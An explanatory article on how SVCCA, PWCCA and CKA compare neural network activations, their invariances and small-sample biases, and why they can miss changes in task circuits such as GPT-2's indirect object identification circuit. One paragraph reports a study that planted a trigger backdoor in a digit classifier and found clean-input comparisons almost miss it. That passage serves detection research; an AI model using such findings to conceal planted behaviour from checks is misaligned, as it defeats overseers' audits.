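# What CKA and SVCCA measure in neural networks, and why they can miss changes in task-specific circuits

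## What does it mean to compare two networks from the inside?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) are statistical measures of how similar two neural networks are internally. A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of simple units called neurons, and each neuron has a numerical value, called its activation, for a given input. CKA and SVCCA compare the activations of two networks on the same inputs and give a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the activations are equivalent under that measure. SVCCA dates from 2017 and CKA from 2019. Researchers also use them to compare two layers of one network, or one network before and after further training.

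### The representation matrix

The comparison starts from a fixed set of *n* inputs, the comparison inputs, on which both networks run. Pick a layer with *p* neurons, record every activation, and the result is a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron:

$$R \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times p}, \qquad R_{ij} = \text{activation of neuron } j \text{ on input } i.$$

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this matrix the layer's representation. The second network has its own matrix, with the same *n* rows but possibly a different number of columns.

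A language model's input is a text of many tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own activations, so researchers comparing language models must also choose how to turn each text into a single row. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with a smaller model trained to imitate it, and averages over all the tokens of each text. Averaging is reasonable, but over a long text it dilutes whatever happens at one token.

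The rows of the two matrices correspond because the inputs are the same, but the columns, one per neuron, do not. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so neuron 17 in one network has no special relation to neuron 17 in another.

Networks can differ by more than the order of their units, so finding the best pairing between units is not enough to compare them. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried such pairings on four image classifiers that had the same design and nearly the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%) but were trained from different random starting weights. They correlated the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some units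 had a near-perfect match and others had no close match. They attribute this to the networks learning to cover the same low-dimensional subspaces with different individual units. For example, one network might use six units for human faces and another five, which leaves one of the six without a partner.

One-to-one matches are rarer still in language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) correlated neurons across GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds, using 100 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if its highest correlation with a neuron in each other model exceeded a randomly rotated baseline by more than 0.5, on average across those models. In one medium-sized model, 1.27% of neurons (1,253 of 98,304) passed, and in a small one 4.16% did. They admit that the threshold is arbitrary, but no sensible threshold would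 show a general correspondence between neurons. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that the share rose from under 5% to nearly 6% during training.

CKA and SVCCA therefore don't require neurons to be matched between networks. Their scores stay the same under certain transformations of the columns, such as reordering the neurons or rotating the whole representation. Each such transformation is called an invariance of the score. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure cannot distinguish representations that are equivalent under its invariances, so choosing a score also means choosing which differences count.

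### Transformers and the residual stream

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. For each token a transformer maintains a vector, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. In GPT-2 small, the version that matters most here, the vector has 768 entries and there are 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

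$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell$$

Here $a_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head *h* and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP. An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens (it "attends" to those with large weights), takes information from those tokens' residual streams, and adds it to the current token's stream. An MLP processes each token separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains what follows from this additive structure. The heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its own term to the sum. By the end of GPT-2 small, the residual stream is the sum of the initial encoding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, and a representation taken there records only the total. The stream also has no preferred axes. If it is rotated, and every weight matrix that touches it is rotated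 to compensate, the model behaves as before. Matching columns one by one would therefore be pointless here even in principle, which is a good argument for scores that ignore rotation.

### A circuit: indirect object identification

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

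Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. Over 100,000 prompts, the gap averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task to test methods, but the baselines they report vary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain most of the discrepancy, so it is unwise to compare accuracies across papers directly.

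A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to 26 of the 144 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class of head | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | from the word after the first "John" back to "John" | a copy of the name, one word further on |
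| Duplicate Token | from the second "John" to the first | a signal that the name is a repeat, with the position of the first mention |
| Induction | from the second "John" to the word after the first | the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | from the last word to the second "John" | a signal that lowers the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | from the last word to "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
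| Negative Name Mover | from the last word to "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | varies from head to head | the Name Movers' work, when those are out of action |

The evidence for these roles comes mainly from activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which uses two prompts that differ in one respect, here called intact and corrupted. The model runs on one prompt and its activations are saved, then it runs on the other with the chosen component's activation overwritten by the saved value. If a value copied from the intact run restores the behaviour on the corrupted prompt, the component was sufficient to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component was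 necessary, which it was if the behaviour breaks on the intact prompt. Redundant components can fail this second test when patched one at a time, because the unpatched one still produces the behaviour.

Wang and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, in which the replaced activation reaches only a chosen target later in the network. They ran an IOI prompt but replaced one head's output with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names. When the target was the model's output scores, patching any of three heads in layers 9 and 10, the Name Movers, sharply reduced the logit difference. Patching either of two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, increased it. Working backwards, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that control where the Name Movers attend. Patching all four shifted that attention towards "John". They then traced these four heads back to the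 Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and the Induction heads back to the Previous Token heads.

To check the circuit, they replaced every head outside it with that head's average activation. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference, which is a good result but not a complete account. When they searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They also left the MLPs intact. More generally, a patching result holds for the prompts used to produce it, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that variations in the method can change the interpretation. The IOI circuit is considered known by the field's standards, but those standards do not require proof.

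### Three kinds of similarity

The idea of a circuit helps clarify what it could mean for two networks to be "the same inside". Functional similarity means that the networks' outputs or task performance agree. Representational similarity means that their activations agree, apart from differences that the chosen measure ignores. Mechanistic similarity means that the internal causal steps leading to a behaviour agree. Gurnee and colleagues further distinguish the algorithm from the individual components that carry it out.

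Two networks can match in representation and function but differ in mechanism. Suppose each has a layer with two neurons, and on every comparison input both neurons equal 1 if a name occurs twice and 0 if not. Network A's readout, the later weights that turn the representation into an output, uses only the first neuron, while network B's uses only the second. The two representation matrices are identical, so any similarity score is at its maximum, and the outputs are identical too. Yet setting the first neuron to zero changes A's output but not B's. The similarity score can't detect this difference because it doesn't use the readout weights.

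Real networks have similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the Backup Name Movers took over. The intact and damaged models do the task about equally well with different heads. The experiment did not compare their representations, so it shows only that different mechanisms can produce nearly the same function. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives an exact example with two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical probability laws at a chosen delay. Observing inputs and outputs at that delay cannot distinguish the networks, however many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

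The relationship between representation and function is less clear. Klabunde and colleagues argue that if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with the same outputs may have quite different representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows analytically that, in two-layer linear networks, representational and functional similarity can each occur without the other. However, the paper adds that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task.

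*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) appears to contradict this, since it derives functional similarity on every deterministic task from representational similarity. The conflict arises mostly because the paper defines representational similarity as a demanding condition about reconstructing the input itself, which a high CKA or SVCCA score does not establish. In practice, Faumi and Sumanathilaka's pair of models had fairly high CKA between layers even though the IOI circuit did not survive in the smaller model.

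A weakness of functional similarity is that it depends on the inputs used to measure it. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, trained a small classifier on house-number digits, then planted a backdoor meant to make it answer "9" whenever an image had a small black diamond in the corner. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The researchers then scored how sharply output similarity separated the models before the backdoor from those after it. The separation was 0.62 on images with the diamond but only 0.09 on clean images, so a comparison using only clean images would have almost entirely missed the change.

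It is also unclear at what level of detail two networks must match to have "the same mechanism". *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained on modular addition (sums such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock) learn qualitatively different algorithms, depending on their width and how strongly they use attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms, though different in their low-level details, carry out the same abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Both claims can be true because they describe the networks at different levels. A claim that two networks share a mechanism should therefore state its level of description, just as a similarity score should come with its invariances stated.

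### What the scores are for

Most people who use CKA and SVCCA have broader questions than whether one circuit is intact, such as which layer of a deep network corresponds to which layer of a shallower one, or whether wide and narrow architectures learn similar representations. Researchers also commonly use these measures to find where a model changed. They compare each layer before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), and the layers with the lowest similarity scores are the ones whose representations changed most. They can study forgetting, where new training destroys an old skill, in the same way.

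CKA can detect a large change only faintly. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained their digit classifier on 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9 and restored it. CKA, applied here to the model's outputs, reflected the addition and removal of the 9 only weakly and ambiguously. Their own measure, which is computed from the weights, separated the stages clearly, but it requires a special class of networks that excludes GPT-2.

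The IOI circuit illustrates the difficulty. Its 26 heads act at a few tokens in sentences of one particular form, and three of them do most of the final copying. A CKA or SVCCA score for layer 9 or 10 covers everything in that layer's representation, on whatever inputs the researcher chose, so it is unclear what one can conclude from it about a single task.

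## How do SVCCA and CKA turn activations into one number?

SVCCA and CKA both start from two representation matrices recorded on the same $n$ comparison inputs. $X$ has $p_1$ columns and comes from one network, and $Y$ has $p_2$ columns and comes from the other. Both methods first subtract each column's mean, because a neuron's average activation carries no information about which input the network is processing. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ refer to the centred matrices. SVCCA then works with their columns, while CKA works with their rows.

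### SVCCA

A column of $X$ lists one neuron's activations on all $n$ inputs, so it is a vector in $n$-dimensional space. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats a neuron as this vector and a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. The subspace contains every pattern of values across the inputs that a weighted sum of the neurons can produce. Two layers can span the same subspace even when their individual neurons have very different activations, and SVCCA measures how similar the two subspaces are.

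The first operation is a singular value decomposition, which factorises the centred matrix:

$$X = U_X \Sigma_X V_X^\top$$

The columns of $U_X$ are patterns over the inputs, perpendicular to each other and of length 1. The diagonal of $\Sigma_X$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give the size of each pattern, and the columns of $V_X$ give the mix of neurons that produces it. These patterns are the principal components of the representation, and the variance along the $i$-th is proportional to $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$. The researcher keeps just enough of the top components to explain a chosen share of the variance, usually 99%.

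It is not entirely clear what the 99% refers to, because Raghu and colleagues apply it to the variance in their main text but to the sum of the singular values in their appendix formula. Later users mostly go by variance, including Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Looking Inside LLMs* and the software documented in Spectre's *Comparator Svcca*. The choice can greatly change how many directions are kept. For example, a layer might have one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.1. The first component has 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01%, so a variance threshold keeps one direction. The singular values add up to 20, so a threshold on their sum keeps the 99 directions needed to reach 19.8. SVCCA would then average up to 99 correlations instead of using just one.

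Next comes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936, applied to the truncated matrices. It finds a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xw,\ Ys)$$

It then finds the most correlated pair among the sums that are uncorrelated with those already found, and repeats this until the smaller representation has no directions left. This gives canonical correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots \ge \rho_r$, each between 0 and 1, where $r$ is the number of directions retained in the smaller representation.

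In practice, we can compute the canonical correlations without a search. Let $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, meaning sets of perpendicular unit vectors that span them. We can use the retained columns of $U_X$ and $U_Y$. The canonical correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. This calculation does not use $\Sigma_X$ or $\Sigma_Y$, so once a direction is retained, its variance has no further effect.

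The last step is to average:

$$\text{SVCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$$

The score is 1 when every retained direction of the smaller representation is an exact linear function of the other representation, and 0 when the two have no linear relation.

There are other ways to summarise the list of correlations. Klabunde and colleagues give the mean squared correlation as the other standard choice, which produces lower numbers. If every correlation is 0.7, the mean is 0.7 and the mean square is 0.49. The software library Spectre averages only five canonical correlations by default, which will usually raise the score if they are the five largest. Ecco, another library, lets the user set the number of directions to keep instead of a percentage. Huang and colleagues, who compare attention heads, replace the mean with a sum of $\operatorname{atanh}(\rho_i)$, which gives near-perfect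 correlations extra weight and can exceed 1. SVCCA values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers made the same choices.

SVCCA truncates each layer's activations before applying CCA so that noise doesn't lower the score. Suppose two layers share 50 directions, and each has 150 more that contain only weak, unrelated noise. Plain CCA averages 50 correlations of 1 with 150 near 0 and gives about 0.25. Truncation removes the noise, which raises the score to about 1. In a slightly different example from Raghu and colleagues, layer A has 50 directions, and layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A's. B's other 150 directions are noise, while C's are useful. Plain CCA cannot distinguish the pair A and B from the pair A and C. Truncation removes B's noise directions and keeps C's useful ones, so B and C now differ in their number of directions. But the averaged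 score divides by the number of directions in the smaller layer, so it is still 1 for both pairs. SVCCA can therefore give its maximum score when one layer contains a great deal that the other lacks.

They also have experimental evidence that a layer's accuracy depends on few directions. They trained two convolutional networks (image classifiers that apply the same small filters at every position of an image) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They then restricted a 512-neuron layer to the directions that SVCCA ranked highest. Without retraining, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Matching that accuracy with individual neurons, chosen at random or by highest activation, required far more than 25.

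### PWCCA

SVCCA's average gives every retained direction equal weight. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) questioned this in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*. They compared layers at many points in training with the same layers at the end. Performance levelled off while many of the canonical correlations were still changing, so it evidently didn't depend on those directions settling. They then tracked the 100 directions that agreed best between an early point and the halfway point of training, and the 100 that agreed worst. The first group stayed stable through training, while the second quickly drifted away. Morcos and colleagues interpret the stable part as signal and the unstable part as noise.

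Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\text{PWCCA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{j} \left|\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical pattern in the first network, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the column of neuron $j$. The weight $\alpha_i$ is large if many neurons have a large component along that pattern. The weights come from only one network, so swapping the networks can change the score.

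Morcos and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 datapoints. The two simulated "networks" shared a signal in between 20 and 199 dimensions, and the rest held independent noise. As the share of signal fell, the plain mean fell with it, SVCCA did somewhat better, and PWCCA barely changed. However, they had made the noise weaker than the signal, as they expect in real networks, so a weighting by size was likely to do best.

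The weighting also made a difference on real networks. One group of five networks learned CIFAR-10 with its true labels, and another group learned the same images with randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. Unweighted CCA showed the same broad pattern but missed an increase in similarity over the final two layers. In a separate experiment, wider networks were more similar to one another, and the correlation between PWCCA distance (1 minus the score) and test accuracy was −0.96. Because the researchers deliberately varied width, it may well drive both quantities, so the correlation does not show that similarity predicts accuracy in general.

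### CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from the rows. The dot product of two rows of $X$ measures how similarly the network responds to two inputs. All the pairs together make an $n \times n$ matrix for each network:

$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top$$

The rows and columns of $K$ and $L$ correspond to inputs, not neurons, so they have the same size even if the layers have different widths. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ refers to the same two inputs in both, so we can compare the matrices entry by entry. If the inputs were IOI prompts, for example, each entry would measure how similar a model's activations are on two of the prompts.

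The comparison uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Multiplying a similarity matrix by $H$ on both sides centres its rows and columns. This changes nothing for dot products of already centred activations, but it is necessary for other kinds of similarity. The trace is then the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centred matrices. This sum is large if the pairs of inputs that are similar in one network are also similar in the other.

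HSIC grows with the size of the activations, since doubling every activation in $X$ quadruples it. CKA divides this effect out:

$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

If each centred similarity matrix is read as a single vector of $n^2$ numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For dot products, the formula reduces to linear CKA:

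$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other. Comparing similarities between inputs therefore comes to the same thing as adding up squared covariances over all pairs of neurons. If each layer has just one neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation between them, while CCA gives the correlation itself (without its sign). A correlation of 0.9 would give a CKA of 0.81 and a CCA of 0.9, so equal values of the two scores do not mean equal similarity.

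Kornblith and colleagues point out that statisticians already knew linear CKA as the RV coefficient and as Tucker's congruence coefficient, which dates from 1951.

Measures of similarity between inputs other than the dot product, known as kernels, give other versions of CKA. The usual alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

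RBF CKA counts two inputs as similar only if the distance between their activations is small relative to the bandwidth $\sigma$ (not a singular value). Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs. They found that linear and RBF CKA gave similar results in most experiments, and they used linear CKA by default.

### The same overlaps with different weights

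SVCCA and CKA look quite different as procedures, but Kornblith and colleagues show that they combine the same ingredients. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th principal component of the first representation and $v_j$ the $j$-th of the second, both scaled to length 1. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be their eigenvalues, which are proportional to their variances. The squared overlap of the two components is $o_{ij} = \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$, and linear CKA is:

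$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,o_{ij}}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)\left(\sum_j b_j^2\right)}}$$

The mean squared canonical correlation, with $p_1$ the smaller width, is:

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} o_{ij}$$

CCA adds up the squared overlaps without weighting them. CKA first multiplies each one by the product of the two components' eigenvalues, so if one pair of components has ten times the variance of another pair in both networks, the same squared overlap counts a hundred times as much.

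SVCCA and CKA can give very different scores for the same pair of layers. Suppose each layer has two principal components, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. In one case, the networks share the large component exactly and their small components are unrelated. In the other, they share only the small component. The table also includes linear regression, which measures the fraction of the variance in $X$ explained by the best linear prediction from $Y$.

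| Score | Only the large component shared | Only the small component shared |
|---|---|---|
| CCA or SVCCA (99% threshold) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Linear regression | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

CCA weights the large and small components 1:1, PWCCA 3:1, regression 9:1 and CKA 81:1. SVCCA behaves like CCA here because its 99% variance cutoff keeps both components. If the small component held less than 1% of the variance, SVCCA would drop it, and it would not affect the score.

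The measures are closely related. Kornblith and colleagues prove that squaring both the correlations and the dot products in PWCCA's weights turns PWCCA into linear regression. They also show that $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ equals linear CKA computed on the orthonormal bases $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$, up to a factor that depends on the widths. CCA therefore amounts to CKA after rescaling every direction to equal variance.

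### Invariances

The different weights lead to different invariances. An invertible linear map can rotate a representation and stretch or shear it by different amounts in different directions, as long as it doesn't collapse any direction to zero. An orthogonal map only rotates or reflects the representation, such as by reordering the neurons. Uniform scaling multiplies all activations by one positive number.

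| Score | Any invertible linear map | Orthogonal map | Uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | only if the same subspace survives the cut | yes | yes |
| PWCCA | no | no | yes |
| Linear HSIC | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes |
| RBF CKA | no | yes | yes, if the bandwidth scales with the distances |

PWCCA is not invariant to rotation, because its weights sum absolute values neuron by neuron and so depend on the choice of axes.

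Raghu and colleagues designed SVCCA with invariance to invertible linear maps in mind, and there is a good argument for it. The next layer's weights $W$ can compensate for any invertible map $A$, just as they can for a rotation of the residual stream. If we replace $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$, the product $XW$ stays the same. A score that changes when $A$ stretches the activations is therefore measuring a difference that has no effect on the output.

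Kornblith and colleagues accept that the function does not change, but they still reject the invariance. One of their objections is a theorem. Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n \times p$ matrices of rank $n$, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. Let $s$ be any score that stays the same when one multiplies the first representation by an invertible matrix. Then for every third representation $Z$:

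$$s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

The $n$ rows of $X$ are linearly independent, so we can add $p-n$ rows to make an invertible square matrix $X'$, and likewise extend $Y$ to $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible, and $XA = Y$. The invariance then gives $s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$.

If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its activations have full rank, then some weighted sum of its neurons can produce any pattern of values over those inputs. All such layers span the same subspace, so CCA gives any two of them a score of 1, even if one is trained and the other is random. (Centring lowers the largest possible rank for $n$ inputs to $n-1$, but the argument still holds for two layers that both reach it.) For example, CCA on 500 prompts with one row each would return 1 for any two layers of GPT-2 small's 768-entry residual stream with full-rank activations.

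Image models can easily reach this limit. When Raghu and colleagues compare different convolutional layers, they treat every combination of filter and image position as a separate neuron, which can produce a huge number of columns. Kornblith and colleagues note that some layers have more neurons than the training set has images, so even using all the training data would not avoid the limit. SVCCA partly avoids the theorem's limit because its truncation depends on variance and can cut the number of directions well below $n$, though this isn't guaranteed.

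Their other objection holds even with unlimited data. Stretching a representation doesn't change the network's current function, but it changes how the network would learn from there. In linear models, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of highest variance, so if training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. Rotating the inputs does not have this effect. The highest-variance directions also arrange images similarly across networks. Kornblith and colleagues coloured CIFAR-10 images by their position on the top two principal components of one network, then plotted them on those of a differently initialised network, and the two layouts looked alike. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these large components, and methods such as image style transfer use those distances. A score with full linear invariance ignores this information, so it cannot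 distinguish the two columns of the example above.

These are good reasons to think that variance reflects what training produces and what networks have in common, but they don't establish that a direction's variance measures its importance for the output. The next layer's weights may amplify a low-variance direction and ignore a high-variance one.

### Matching layers across networks

The main experimental evidence for CKA is a test that Kornblith and colleagues devised. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. The networks' average accuracy was 89.4%. For every layer in one network, they found the layer in another network with the highest similarity score. If the score works, the two layers should be at the same depth. They repeated this for all the networks and averaged the percentage of correct matches, leaving out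 the final layer of class scores.

The test is useful because it has a right answer. Nobody knows the true similarity between two layers, but it is reasonable to expect the fourth layer of one network to resemble the fourth layer of its twin more than the seventh. A similar test compared the encoders of ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens as input. The encoder is the part that processes the English text, and each one has 12 sublayers that alternate between attention and MLP. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for the convolutional networks and for the transformers, with the transformer representations taken from the residual stream.

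| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean square | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean square | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.2 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
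| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 90.0 |

On the convolutional networks, linear CKA matched corresponding layers correctly almost every time, while the next best method outside the CKA family succeeded less than half the time. The networks have nine layers before the class scores, so random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time, and the whole CCA family was close to that or below it. SVCCA did not recover the layer structure at any of the thresholds tested. HSIC scored 22.2% and CKA 99.3%, although the two differ only in normalisation.

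Kornblith and colleagues also tested CKA on a convolutional network that they made two, four and eight times deeper by repeating its layers. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.8% at twice the depth, then fell to 93.7% at four times and 91.3% at eight times. In the deepest network, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one by CKA, which suggests that they did little. The team then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations, and the classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. This agrees with the CKA result and does not depend on any similarity score. CKA also matched layers sensibly across networks with different architectures, while the other scores did not.

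The transformer results are less favourable to linear CKA. It came second to last, although every score did much better than the roughly 8% expected from guessing. Results were mixed at other points in the sublayer. Linear CKA beat both versions of CCA directly after a step that rescales each coordinate (95.6% against 87.8% for mean squared CCA), but lost to both after the normalisation step before it (78.6% against 87.8%) and after the attention or MLP operation (86.0% against 95.3%). CCA is invariant to the rescaling and so cannot detect it, which Kornblith and colleagues count against it. Transformer layers all have the same width and the test used many tokens, which probably both help CCA. Linear CKA's 99.3% does not carry over to the residual stream of a transformer, which most people now want to compare. Only RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 did well on both kinds of network.

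The test also checks only whether a score ranks whole layers correctly against other whole layers. To pass, the score must be much less sensitive to differences between two random initialisations than to differences between depths. This is appropriate for finding corresponding layers, but it doesn't show that the score would detect a change inside one layer that is smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

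Kornblith and colleagues also measured how strongly the similarity matrix of one network acts on the principal components of the other, which indicates what linear CKA picks up in these networks. The two networks shared their largest components, but the number they shared was much smaller than the width of the layer. In the layer just before the class scores, they shared about 10 of 64 dimensions, which is close to the number of classes in CIFAR-10 (ten).

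### Too few inputs, too few neurons

Small input samples inflate all of these scores, and they inflate CCA severely. The neurodatascience tutorial *Canonical Correlation Analysis* gives the minimum number of samples as the sum of the ranks of the two matrices. With fewer samples, the two subspaces must overlap. For two residual streams of width 768, the minimum is 1,536 inputs. With 1,000 inputs, at least 537 of the 768 canonical correlations equal exactly 1, whatever the networks compute, so the mean is at least about 0.7.

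Even above the minimum number of datapoints, chance raises the score. notebook.community's *001 Introduction*, a code tutorial for SVCCA, generates two layers of random numbers, with 100 and 50 neurons and 2,000 datapoints, with a code comment that their similarity should be very low. For independent random data, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is roughly the larger width divided by the number of datapoints. Here that is 0.05, or correlations of around 0.2. With 200 datapoints, the mean would be 0.5, and the typical correlation between the random layers would be about 0.7.

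CKA has no hard limit of this kind, but it is also biased upwards. For two unrelated layers of width $p$ whose directions all have equal variance, linear CKA on $n$ inputs is roughly $p/(n+p)$. At width 768, this gives 0.88 for 100 inputs, 0.50 for 768 inputs and 0.07 for 10,000. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but it is still a concern with only a few hundred prompts.

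Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, explain where the bias comes from. HSIC multiplies matching entries of two similarity matrices, and the diagonal entries compare each input with itself. Such entries are large in every network, so they push the total up even if the networks have nothing in common. The standard correction, from earlier work by Song and colleagues, sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match:

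$$\widehat{\text{HSIC}} = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L\, \mathbf{1}\right]$$

Here $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the similarity matrices with zeros on the diagonal. Using this estimate in the CKA ratio gives debiased CKA.

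Sampling neurons causes a similar problem. When a neuroscientist records a small fraction of the cells in a brain region to draw conclusions about the whole region, the terms $\text{HSIC}(K,K)$ and $\text{HSIC}(L,L)$ in CKA's denominator include products of a neuron with itself, which are again too large. A correction by Chun and colleagues leaves those products out. Whether artificial networks require this correction depends on the question. If a researcher has recorded all 768 entries of two residual streams and wants to compare just those two models, the columns are not a sample, and only the correction for inputs applies.

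Even with both corrections, some bias remains. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. CKA is a ratio, and a ratio of unbiased estimates is not in general unbiased. They therefore study a related quantity without the division, the centred kernel distance (CKD):

$$\text{CKD}^2 = \langle \bar k, \bar k\rangle + \langle \bar h, \bar h\rangle - 2\langle \bar k, \bar h\rangle$$

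Here $\bar k$ and $\bar h$ are the two networks' centred similarity functions over the population of inputs, and the brackets stand for the population version of HSIC. The squared distance does have an unbiased estimator. It can also be interpreted as the average difference, over random tasks, between the signals that linear decoders extract from the two networks.

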